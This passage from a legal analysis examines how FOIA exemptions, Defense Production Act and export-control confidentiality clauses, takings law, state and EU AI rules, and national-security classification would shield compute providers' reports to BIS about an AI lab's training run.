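The Supreme Court reversed the ruling and discarded the competitive-harm test. The majority reasoned that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The three partial dissenters agreed that the old test was too strict, but they wanted some proof of genuine harm to the owner's business. Otherwise, they argued, government and business could hide whatever they both preferred to keep quiet.

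The majority did not decide whether information stays confidential if the government gives no assurance of privacy, because the grocers had received one. Since then, trial judges in Washington have mostly treated an assurance as one factor among several, while some judges elsewhere have assumed that the law requires one. An implied assurance can be enough. According to the Justice Department's guide, courts agree that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the agency warned it that the information would become public. One California judge found such a warning in a loan application that mentioned FOIA and the Privacy Act.

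The wording on a reporting form could decide a FOIA case. In 2024 BIS clearly promised to treat answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act. A standard notice that the agency "may disclose this information as required by law" would give a requester an argument for disclosure. A cloud company should ask for a written promise of confidentiality before it files.

### The harm requirement

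Congress had already added its own harm requirement for requests made after June 2016. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Argus Leader's request was older, so the Supreme Court did not consider the new rule. The requirement does not apply to information withheld under Exemption 3, which is one reason companies would prefer a statute that specifically forbids disclosure.

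Judges disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019, a trial court in Washington held that it protects the company's economic interests, and that the agency had to foresee genuine harm to them before withholding information. A trial court in California held the same year that it protects the privacy of the information itself. Under that reading, the agency can always foresee harm, because publishing a secret ends its privacy.

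Seife's case was the first on this question to reach an appeals court. Chin rejected the California view because it would give the 2016 amendment no effect. The Second Circuit held that the exemption protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, but it required little proof of harm to them. An executive of the drug company swore that rivals could use its unpublished study data to save time on their own research and to predict its plans. One of Seife's experts had conceded that the data had "small incremental value to competitors". The court saw this as a disagreement about the size of the harm, which did not matter, and refused to require a calculation of lost value.

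Agencies must still show foreseeable harm for each item they withhold. *Court opinions issued May 8, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026) describes a May 2026 Sixth Circuit ruling on records of the Tennessee Valley Authority's dealings with two industry groups. The court let the agency withhold membership lists and the terms of an insurance policy. It reversed on purely logistical documents and the name of the insurer's negotiator because the agency had described no foreseeable commercial harm from releasing them. The Ninth Circuit did not decide the foreseeable-harm question in the workforce case because it had already found that the reports were not commercial.

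The Second Circuit's wording creates a problem for Lab A, because the submitter is the cloud company. If a competitor learns when Lab A will finish training, most of the harm falls on Lab A. Courts have considered the interests of third parties under Exemption 4, including borrowers whose lenders had supplied the documents and power companies whose safety reports came from a consortium, but those cases predate the 2016 amendment. The cloud company would be wise to describe its own losses as well, such as customers who leave because it could not keep their plans private.

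### Partial release and lawsuits by the provider

Even if BIS can withhold most of the report, it must release the rest if it can reasonably separate it. The cloud company has some influence over what is released. In the Seife case, the FDA sent the study reports to the drug company, and the two spent August 2017 adding and removing redactions. An agency can also prove that information is confidential and still lose because it didn't show that it had released enough. According to FOIA Advisor, the Army Corps of Engineers showed in a dispute over construction bids that the bids were private and that disclosure would do harm, but not that it had released everything it could separate.

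An agency can withhold a harmless-looking item if it would help a reader work out a protected one. In the execution-drug case, the D.C. Circuit rejected the government's claim that contract terms would identify the suppliers, because the government had not shown how. Back in the trial court, the government explained how a reader could match the terms with public information, and the judge let it withhold them. BIS could make the same argument for withholding the cluster's speed and chip type, because a reader could use them to calculate the number of chips, but it would have to show the court the calculation.

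Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not by itself forbid release. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, bars federal officials from disclosing trade secrets and other business information, including information about a company's operations, style of work, income or expenditures, unless the law authorizes it. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so under that ruling officials generally have no discretion to release exempt business information. But the Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in 2019, and the Act may no longer cover everything in it.

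An agency need not foresee harm if another law prohibits disclosure, so the Trade Secrets Act could also remove the harm requirement. But each law depends on the other, because FOIA requires release unless a law prohibits it, and the Trade Secrets Act prohibits release unless a law authorizes it. Neither the Second Circuit nor the Ninth had to resolve this.

If BIS decides to release the report over the cloud company's objections, the company can sue to stop it, in what lawyers call a "reverse FOIA" suit. Such suits go back to *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing records about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company the right to bring such a suit. The company can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, as the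 Department of Justice's *OIP Guidance* explains.

The judge then asks whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably, and normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it decided. A company that sent BIS two vague paragraphs will have trouble adding a detailed explanation later. These suits can succeed with good evidence. In 1999, for example, the D.C. Circuit stopped NASA from releasing McDonnell Douglas's item-by-item prices for launch services.

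When the requester sues instead, BIS has to defend its decision to withhold, and the cloud company can join the case as the grocers did. The Supreme Court required the grocers to show only that disclosure would likely hurt them financially, and Lab A could probably show the same.

### The six fields

No court appears to have ruled on a compute-provider report, so the results below are predictions. They assume that the cloud company objected properly and that BIS promised confidentiality.

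| Field | Is it commercial? | Harm to the cloud company | What BIS would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes, as a customer's identity | Rivals approach Lab A | Withhold the name unless it is public |
| Scale | Yes, as the amount of service sold | Rivals estimate its capacity and prices | Withhold |
| Dates | Yes, as terms of the rental | Rivals time their offers to the end of the booking | Withhold while the dates are current |
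| Location | Arguable | Small if people already know the site | Release a public address |
| Chip type | Yes, as a description of the service | Rivals work out its price per chip | Withhold, at least alongside the speed |
| Security measures | Arguable | Customers leave after a break-in | Withhold, with some risk of losing in court |

Case law most directly supports withholding customers' identities, but only while they are private. A cloud company that has named Anthropic as a customer in a prospectus, as SpaceX has, cannot claim that name is confidential in its reports to BIS. It could still protect the name of a start-up customer that has announced nothing.

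Details of security measures would do the most damage if a spy obtained them, but it is uncertain whether they count as commercial. Courts disagreed about comparable material in 2021. A New York court decided that the design of Volkswagen's compliance program was not commercial because the government had not connected it to things like sales or profits, while a Washington court accepted that a bank's systems for detecting financial crime were commercial. A cloud company's best argument is that customers pay for security as part of the service, but a developer guarding its own cluster cannot make that argument.

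The harm also fits this exemption poorly. If a foreign intelligence service used the description to steal Lab A's model, the main damage would be to Lab A and to national security, but the cloud company would have to show that it would lose business as well. That seems plausible, and the Second Circuit did not ask for much evidence. Still, it is odd for the protection of a list of weak points in a building's defenses to depend partly on how well a company's lawyers describe its lost revenue.

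### A site that public permits already show

Suppose the cloud company has applied for an air-quality permit for its backup generators. The public permit gives the company's name, the address and the generators' capacity. BIS would have little basis for withholding the address. In 2021 a Washington court refused to treat a street address as private when the business had published it on its own website, and a public permit application is much the same. In the food-stamp case, the Agriculture Department similarly released the stores' addresses and contested only the release of their sales.

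The permit does not mention Lab A, the speed of the cluster or the summer booking, so BIS could keep withholding those details. In the construction-bid case, the Army Corps had opened part of the bids in public, and the judge held that this did not make the rest public. Releasing the address would still reveal one new fact, that the site was large enough to report. To prevent that, BIS would have to show how the address could lead someone to information the company has kept private.

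The requester's case is harder if the cloud company tried to hide the site, for example by applying for the permit through a shell company and having local officials sign confidentiality agreements, even if outside analysts found it anyway from satellite images. The Supreme Court's test depends on how the owner treats the information, and this owner has treated it as private. The requester has a better argument under the harm requirement, because releasing an address that analysts have already published should do little further damage. The requester can support this argument by sending BIS the published address with the request. The court rejected Seife's argument that similar data was already public, because he did not specify which data or when it had come out.

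### A training run that Lab A has announced

In the second case, BIS refuses the law firm's request in October. In November Lab A releases its model and announces that it finished training in August, using about 2.7 × 10^26 operations. The law firm sues in December. Chin noted that a court judges a FOIA decision as of the time the agency made it, so the refusal could still be lawful even though some of the information is now public.

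The firm could file a new request, and BIS would then have to accept that the August date and the total number of operations are no longer private. The firm might not need a new request. During Seife's lawsuit, the trial judge ordered the drug company to check its redactions against what had become public, and Seife received some pages again with the text restored.

The announcement would not make the whole report releasable. Lab A has not disclosed the cluster's speed, site or chip type, and the booking dates reveal the cloud company's business terms as well as Lab A's plans. The cloud company could argue that a rival would still want to know how long its customers book. That argument would weaken over time, and by the following summer BIS might struggle to explain how releasing the dates could cause harm.

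Many announcements are too vague to stop BIS from withholding the details of a report. For example, a requester could use SpaceX's statement that Grok 5 was in training to show that the training run existed, but BIS could still withhold its dates and size.

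## Laws that forbid disclosure, and who in government can still see a report

Under Exemption 4, BIS might have to defend each of the six fields in the report on Lab A separately. Exemption 3 avoids most of that work. It applies when a federal law other than FOIA specifically exempts a record from disclosure, and there are hundreds of such laws, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 3*. Two matter here. BIS relied on a clause in the Defense Production Act in its 2024 proposal, and a clause in the export-control law covers the monthly shipment reports that companies file now. Both clauses restrict public disclosure of a report more than its use inside government.

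### How Exemption 3 works

A court asks whether the other law qualifies as a withholding law and, if so, whether it covers the requested record. If both answers are yes, the agency can withhold the record. BIS would not have to show that Lab A's dates are commercial, that the cloud company kept them private or that releasing them would cause harm.

According to Wikipedia's *FOIA Exemption 3 Statutes*, a law can qualify either by leaving the agency no discretion over withholding, or by setting particular criteria for withholding or referring to particular types of matters. A law enacted after 29 October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its section number. Courts look for the bar on disclosure in the statute's own words and do not defer to an agency's interpretation, according to the Department of Justice's guide. A promise of secrecy in a BIS regulation therefore cannot create Exemption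 3 protection that Congress did not provide.

Some of the laws that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding records protect information similar to compute-provider reports. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists a futures-trading law that protects traders' market positions and their customers' names, and the law on merger filings, in which companies tell the government about deals before they close. It also lists a law that lets land managers withhold the location of a significant cave if disclosure would create a substantial risk of harm, theft or destruction. Congress could write a similar clause for buildings that hold unreleased model weights.

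A withholding law can still fail to cover the information it is meant to protect. Before the food-stamp case was decided on Exemption 4, the Agriculture Department had relied on a statute protecting information that stores submit. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers South Dakota, ruled that this statute did not cover the stores' annual sales figures, because the department had obtained them from payment processors rather than from the stores. A clause that protected only what a company files about itself would likewise fail to protect Lab A, whose details come from the cloud company.

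### Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 gives the president the survey power that BIS used in 2024. Paragraph (d) (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) bars anyone from publishing or disclosing information obtained under the section if the president deems it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. The president can lift the bar by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, as does a company that willfully refuses to answer a survey.

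The protection does not depend on whom the information concerns, so it avoids the problem in the food-stamp case. But only the company that files has the right to ask for confidentiality, and Lab A files nothing. BIS's regulations therefore treat every survey answer as confidential whether or not anyone asks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys*. The regulations also override private contracts, so the cloud company has to name Lab A to BIS even if their rental agreement forbids this.

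The regulations also weaken the promise by giving the under secretary who runs BIS, the agency that collects the reports, the president's power to release them. The under secretary could do so only for national defense reasons, but section 705(d) does not require BIS to warn the company first, and judges rarely second-guess officials on defense.

Whether section 705(d) meets the Exemption 3 test is also arguable. It dates from 1950, so it does not need to cite FOIA, but the power to disclose makes it hard to argue that the law leaves no discretion. BIS would do better to argue that the clause refers to a particular type of matter: information from industrial surveys that the government or the supplier has designated confidential. A requester could reply that "whatever the president deems confidential" is not a criterion. That reply is stronger against BIS's blanket rule than against a company's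 own request, so a cloud company should ask for confidentiality in writing even though the regulations make this unnecessary.

The 2024 proposal also had a drafting gap. In its explanation in the Federal Register, BIS said its existing confidentiality rule would protect everything companies submitted, but that rule covers information "submitted in response to a survey". BIS's follow-up questions would clearly have counted as a survey. The quarterly notices might not have been covered, because companies would have sent them without being asked a question, and the proposed text had no confidentiality paragraph of its own. A court might well have accepted BIS's reading, but one more sentence in the proposed rule would have settled the point.

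### Whether the Act is in force

As of 5 December 2026, most powers under the Defense Production Act will lapse in six days unless Congress renews them. Section 705 is not among the four sections that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as permanent.

Congress has recently renewed the Act for short periods. It let the Act's 30 September 2025 deadline pass, then in November extended the Act to 30 January 2026. A defense bill in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then replaced that date with 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

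Congress could still renew the Act for longer. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching one in the Senate. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected either a large year-end package or another temporary extension for expiring programs.

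If the Act lapsed, section 705(a) would let the president keep demanding information for two years. Section 705(d), which bars disclosure, has no such extension. Prosecutors could still charge an official over a leak that happened before the Act expired, but it would be unclear whether the bar applied to later leaks. A court would probably try to avoid reading the statute to allow compulsory collection without confidentiality, because that result would be perverse.

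Export controls provide a helpful precedent. The Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, and the president kept its rules in force under emergency powers. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), the D.C. Circuit allowed the department to keep withholding export-license records under Exemption 3. Title 10 of the U.S. Code also gives the president a similar power to collect information about the defense industry. Its confidentiality clause is nearly identical to the Defense Production Act's but does not depend on that act.

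### The export-control clause

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, is the legal basis for reports under the November 2026 rule. Its confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code section titled *Enforcement*, covers information that BIS obtains through license applications, reporting and recordkeeping requirements, and enforcement work. The clause cites Exemption 3 by number, as a law passed in 2018 must. It covers the monthly shipment reports without any request from the filer. It also covers the customer checks that a chip supplier shows to BIS, but not the supplier's own copies.

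The secretary of commerce can release this information if they determine that doing so is "in the national interest", a looser standard than the one in the Defense Production Act. A secretary who wanted to show how many chips a named company had sent to Malaysia could probably describe the release as in the national interest, but would struggle to show that keeping the figure secret harmed national defense.

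A company would also find it harder to challenge the release. Reverse-FOIA suits depend on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts functions carried out under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. The government could argue that a national-interest determination is one of those functions. The company might still raise a constitutional claim, but it could lose the ordinary route to court, which McDonnell Douglas used to stop NASA from releasing its prices.

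The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers offered no equally strong protection, even though its reports would have contained the most detail about individual customers. It rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency but has no general confidentiality clause for business reports. Exemption 4 would have been the main protection for the reports, and the Trade Secrets Act would have restrained officials from disclosing them.

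| | Section 705(d) | Export-control clause | January 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Survey answers that BIS deems confidential or the filer asks to protect | License applications, required reports, enforcement records | No clause of its own |
| Who can lift the bar | The president, who has delegated the power to the under secretary | The secretary of commerce | Not applicable |
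| Test for release | Secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense | Release is in the national interest | Ordinary FOIA rules |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 unless renewed | None | Never took effect |

### Other agencies, Congress and the courts

Section 705(d) bars people from publishing or disclosing survey answers but does not mention other agencies. A paragraph that Congress added in 1953 and repealed in 1992 suggests that sharing with them is allowed. It expressly forbade disclosing the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War price-control agency, "to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The government can argue that Congress would have mentioned agencies in section 705(d) too if it had meant to include them.

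BIS's practice also suggests that agencies can share reports. It conducts many industrial surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies, and it tailors some questions to the partner agency's needs. BIS cannot send a survey if adequate data are already available from another federal source, a rule that makes sense only if agencies can share. The criminal penalty applies to "any person", so it would cover Defense Department employees if they received the report on Lab A. But the report would then be on a second network, where a second group of employees could open it.

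Officials who obtain information relevant to export-control enforcement, including from reports, must pass it to the other agencies that enforce the controls, unless doing so would endanger intelligence or law-enforcement sources. They may also share licensing and enforcement information, case by case, with agencies that have no enforcement role. The sharing provisions exempt census records and tax returns, which keep their own restrictions. Congress could have exempted compute-provider reports too.

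Congressional committees and subcommittees with jurisdiction are also entitled to export-control information, including individual reports. A request from the chair or the senior minority member is enough, so either party can start the process without a vote. The committee may not disclose information submitted "on a confidential basis" unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest, which gives companies a reason to mark every filing confidential. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also has access and may pass such information only to Congress.

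These restrictions are hard to enforce against a determined legislator. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court ruled the following year that the Constitution's protection for legislative speech shielded him from prosecution for doing so. A member of Congress who read out Lab A's training schedule at a hearing would have the same protection.

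Section 705(d) does not mention Congress, but a company should not expect it to keep its reports from a congressional committee. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. In a 1976 case about another agency's confidentiality law, the D.C. Circuit refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's estimates of its natural gas reserves.

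A court can also order disclosure. FOIA exemptions limit what an agency must give the public, but they do not by themselves decide what a party to a lawsuit can obtain. If a rival sued Lab A for patent infringement and wanted to know when training began, it could ask the court to make BIS produce the report. The text of section 705(d) does not mention a privilege against such demands, so the judge would have to decide whether it creates one. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Census Act shields raw census data from both FOIA requests and discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence.

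The rival would find it easier to demand the copy in the cloud company's own files. The Supreme Court allowed a similar demand in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), requiring a paper company to give the government its retained copies of census reports because the law protected only the originals at the Census Bureau. Congress soon amended the Census Act to protect retained copies, but it has not added such a provision to section 705(d) or the export-control clause. A judge would normally issue a protective order limiting who could read the report, often to the other side's lawyers and experts, but that protection depends on those people obeying the order.

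### Using a report against the company that filed it

A company may worry less about publication than about the government using its report against it. Neither clause does much to prevent such use. BIS tells survey recipients that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding, and that it uses forecasts for aggregate, statistical purposes. Those assurances appear on its website, not in section 705(d), which restricts disclosure of the reports but not how the government uses them.

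The export-control law encourages the government to use reports for enforcement. If a cloud company's monthly report shows that its chips went to a front for a Chinese buyer, BIS can use the report as evidence and must share it with other enforcement agencies. Individuals cannot refuse to comply by invoking the right against self-incrimination, but those who claim that right can receive immunity against use of the compelled statements. Companies do not have this right.

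Other laws restrict use more tightly. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious hacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyberdefense agency. Federal, state and local authorities generally may not take enforcement action against a company using information they obtained solely through its report. Litigants cannot obtain the report, or drafts the company wrote only to prepare it, in discovery or use them as evidence. But if a company fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, the agency can pass what it learns to prosecutors and regulators.

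An older program, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, dates from 2002 and lets companies tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. FOIA requesters cannot get the information, and authorities cannot use it directly in civil suits without the company's written consent. The program still allows disclosure to Congress and use in criminal investigations. It covers only voluntary submissions, so it would not protect a description of a cluster's defenses that BIS had ordered a cloud company to write. The company could submit the same weaknesses to Homeland Security voluntarily, but this would not restrict BIS's use of its own copy.

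Federal statistical agencies offer the strictest model. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act bars the use for enforcement of information that an agency collects under a pledge to use it only for statistics. An employee who willfully discloses that information can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, which is five times the prison term and 25 times the fine in section 705(d).

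Whether a limit on use makes sense depends on why the government wants the report. BIS collects the monthly shipment reports to catch diversion, so a ban on using them for enforcement would defeat their purpose. The 2024 survey was supposed to assess what American industry could supply. A ban on using its answers to punish the filer would have done BIS little harm, except where an answer revealed a serious danger, and it might have drawn franker answers about security weaknesses. The cyber-reporting law could be a model for a workable compromise, since it still lets authorities act on evidence they find independently.

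### When breaking a promise becomes a taking

If the government breaks a statutory promise of secrecy, the company may have a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to be able to sell pesticides. Congress later changed the law to let the agency disclose much of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

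The Supreme Court held that the data were property to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data, and the answer changed with the statute:

- Before 22 October 1972, the law made no specific promise of confidentiality. Disclosure of data from this period was not a taking.
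- From that date through 30 September 1978, a company could designate data as trade secrets and the law expressly barred the agency from disclosing them. Using or disclosing these data contrary to that promise could be a taking.
- From 1 October 1978, the law told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its product.

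Monsanto could not stop the disclosure. Its remedy was to claim payment afterwards.

A cloud company that answered BIS's 2024 survey most resembles Monsanto between 1972 and 1978, because section 705(d) explicitly promised confidentiality. The definition of property should also help, because state law usually protects a wider range of trade secrets than FOIA case law does. Lab A's training schedule could therefore be property even though a FOIA court would call it merely commercial information. The survey was also compulsory, so the government could not argue, as it did about pesticide data after 1978, that the company had traded its secrets for a benefit. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The judges did not accept that permission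 to keep selling a lawful product was a sufficient benefit in exchange.

But the promise in section 705(d) has always had an exception. If the under secretary formally determined that secrecy was contrary to national defense, the government would argue that the company knew about this risk when it filed. The taking would be clearer if Congress passed a new law ordering BIS to publish the old survey answers. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably not count as a taking, because the government would not have taken anything, and a claim over an employee's unauthorized leak would face a similar objection. *Monsanto* therefore helps companies least against the leaks they find hardest to prevent. Lab A would also have to show that the government had taken its secret through a report that someone else filed.

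The export-control reports are closer to the pesticide data submitted after 1978. A company that ships chips under a license or an exemption gets permission to do something the law otherwise restricts, and the national-interest exception was already law when it filed.

The AI company xAI has made similar arguments against a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, alleging that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Jesus Bernal, declined to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. He did not finally decide whether the law takes property. The ruling concerned publication rather than a confidential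 report to an agency, but a cloud company that sued over a released report would also have to specify what was secret and why it was valuable.

### California, New York, Europe and the draft federal bill

Newer AI laws contain confidentiality terms, although they mostly cover model developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts these filings from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. State officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Federal law governs public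 access to any report that reaches a federal agency.

SB 53 also lets developers redact the safety documents they publish, provided they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly combines published safety documents with incident reports to the state and allows redactions. When no special clause covers business information, New York's general records law protects it less than the federal one does. To withhold it, an agency must usually show that disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to a company's competitive position, a test much like the one the US Supreme Court rejected in the food-stamp case. A state that copied BIS's 2024 questions without exempting the answers from disclosure could leave Lab A with weaker protection than it would have under federal law.

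The European Union's AI Act requires more of the officials who hold the information. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing power and time they used in training and give this to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Those are two of the most sensitive facts in the report on Lab A. Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, and they must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need them. Neither American clause requires deletion, which is one reason BIS can still hold the 2024 survey answers.

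Article 78 allows national authorities and the Commission to exchange information and to share it with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to suitable confidentiality terms. Duties to provide information under member states' criminal law also continue to apply. A member of the public can ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general access law, which protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A European official may therefore have to weigh the public interest in disclosure, which Exemption 3 does not require of an American official.

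In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill for comment, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, but had not formally introduced it. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Mondaq (2026). Licensed private auditors would check their compliance, so companies outside government would also hold some sensitive material. Neither Mondaq's summary nor FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* mentions any confidentiality protection for the incident reports.

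If the omission survived into law, protection for the incident reports would depend on Exemption 4, unless another withholding law covered them, because a new statute must cite Exemption 3 to qualify under it. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that this override would end in December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026. While the override lasted, developers could lose California's exemption along with its reporting duty, and file similar reports with a federal agency that had weaker grounds for withholding them.

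## Classifying a report as national security information

Besides protecting the report on Lab A as a business secret under the laws described so far, the government could classify it. An official classifies information by formally marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. The marking controls which officials may open a document, which computers may hold it and whether the public can get it. In 2024, BIS evidently did not plan to classify companies' notices, since its draft rule had companies send them by ordinary email.

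### The conditions in Executive Order 13526

The president, rather than Congress, sets the general rules for classification. They are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed that December to replace a 1995 order. The copy on the National Archives' website showed no amendments in June 2025, but a president can rewrite the order at any time.

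An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority". The president and vice president have it, as do agency heads whom the president designates and officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
- The US government owns the information or controls it, or the information was produced by or for the government.
- The information pertains to at least one of eight categories. They include military plans, intelligence methods, foreign relations, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of installations and infrastructure.
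- The official determines that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security" and can identify or describe the damage.

"National security" here means national defense or foreign relations, so a cloud company's lost sales do not count. Officials can mark information Confidential if disclosing it could damage national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage," and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage." An official with significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one who is unsure of the level must choose the lower. The secretary of commerce can classify information up to Secret and can delegate that power within the department. A BIS analyst who lacks that power but writes something that seems to need classifying must protect the document and send it to an agency that can classify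 it, which has 30 days to decide.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security reasons. BIS therefore could not classify the report on Lab A merely because a rival would profit from reading it.

### Testing the case for classification on Lab A

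The argument for classifying compute-provider reports is that the government controls them once they arrive, they concern national security, and a leak would help a foreign adversary steal a powerful model or sabotage the machines that run it.

Government control is the hardest part to settle, because the order does not define "control". The cloud company wrote the report because BIS demanded it, so the report was arguably produced for the government, and BIS certainly controls its own copy. But Lab A's training dates are also in Lab A's calendar and the cloud company's booking system, and BIS controls neither. In a similar situation, the federal security manual for contractors generally bars the government from classifying the results of a company's independent research unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the company asks for classification. A compulsory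 report is not independent research, but the comparison suggests that BIS could classify the copy it holds and probably not the underlying facts in the company's files.

Classifying the report would not protect the same information outside government. The employee who wrote the report could still discuss Lab A's booking with colleagues without needing a clearance. Lab A could announce its training run whenever it liked. A spy who could not get into BIS's classified network could still try to break into the cloud company's own network.

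The report's connection to national security is much easier to show. BIS justified its 2024 proposal by the needs of national defense, so it could hardly argue later that the answers were unrelated to national defense. A June 2026 presidential memo also told agencies to protect frontier models and the data centers that power them from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The classification category for vulnerabilities of installations fits the report's description of guards, access controls and protection of the model weights, and the category for technological and economic matters could cover nearly everything else.

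The damage condition excludes more information. An official would struggle to explain how disclosing that a start-up rents H100 chips would harm national defense, unless the start-up is training a model for the military. Knowing the scale of the run would not help an adversary much either, since outsiders already publish estimates for larger ones. The case for classification is stronger for the address and dates together, and strongest for the security measures, since a spy could use them to plan a theft.

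Even then, the damage depends on what the stolen model can do. If Lab A's model could break into well-defended networks, its theft might cause serious damage and justify a Secret marking. If it were an ordinary commercial chatbot, the official might have little damage to describe. The training run is only starting in June, when the cloud company files, so BIS would have to guess the model's abilities from the size of the run.

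Under the order, BIS could avoid classifying the whole report. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, and when only a small part is, they must put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. BIS could put the security measures in an addendum and leave the other five fields unclassified. It would also have to set a date or event for declassifying whatever it classified. If BIS classified the dates in the report, the model's release would be a suitable time to declassify them, while a description of the building's defenses might stay sensitive for longer. If the official cannot name an earlier date, the information is normally classified for ten years, with a maximum of 25 in most cases.

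A determined official could probably still classify the whole report. Judges tend to accept a plausible prediction of damage to national security, and the instruction to leave doubtful information unclassified does not give anyone a right to sue. The main restraint is probably the inconvenience of working with classified documents.

### A national map of clusters

The case for classifying a collection of reports is stronger because of the aggregation risk. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that no single item reveals and that meets the normal conditions for classification.

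Suppose three cloud companies rent space in the same colocation building, and each reports one customer training a model there in August. No report mentions the other companies' customers. A BIS analyst who sorts the reports by address finds that the building will hold three unreleased models that month. This is a new association, and the analyst can describe the damage from disclosing it: a foreign intelligence service would know where a single break-in would gain the most. If the analyst adds a column for security measures, the table will also show which sites hold the most valuable models behind the weakest defenses. A national map with that information would probably qualify as Secret.

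The case for classifying a map of addresses and chip counts alone would be weaker, because Epoch AI already publishes much of that information. A national total would also be hard to classify because public estimates already give a rival power a rough idea of how far behind it is, though an official could argue that an exact figure would show the gap more precisely. A compilation of the monthly shipment reports might qualify for classification because a smuggling network working for a foreign military could exploit it.

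If BIS classifies the map under the compilation rule but leaves the individual reports on an unclassified system, an intruder who copies them all can build the same map. BIS could prevent this by treating the whole collection as the compilation and moving each report to a classified system when it arrives. Every employee who worked with the collection would then need a clearance, including those who only check whether forms are complete.

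### Controlled unclassified information, nuclear data and patents

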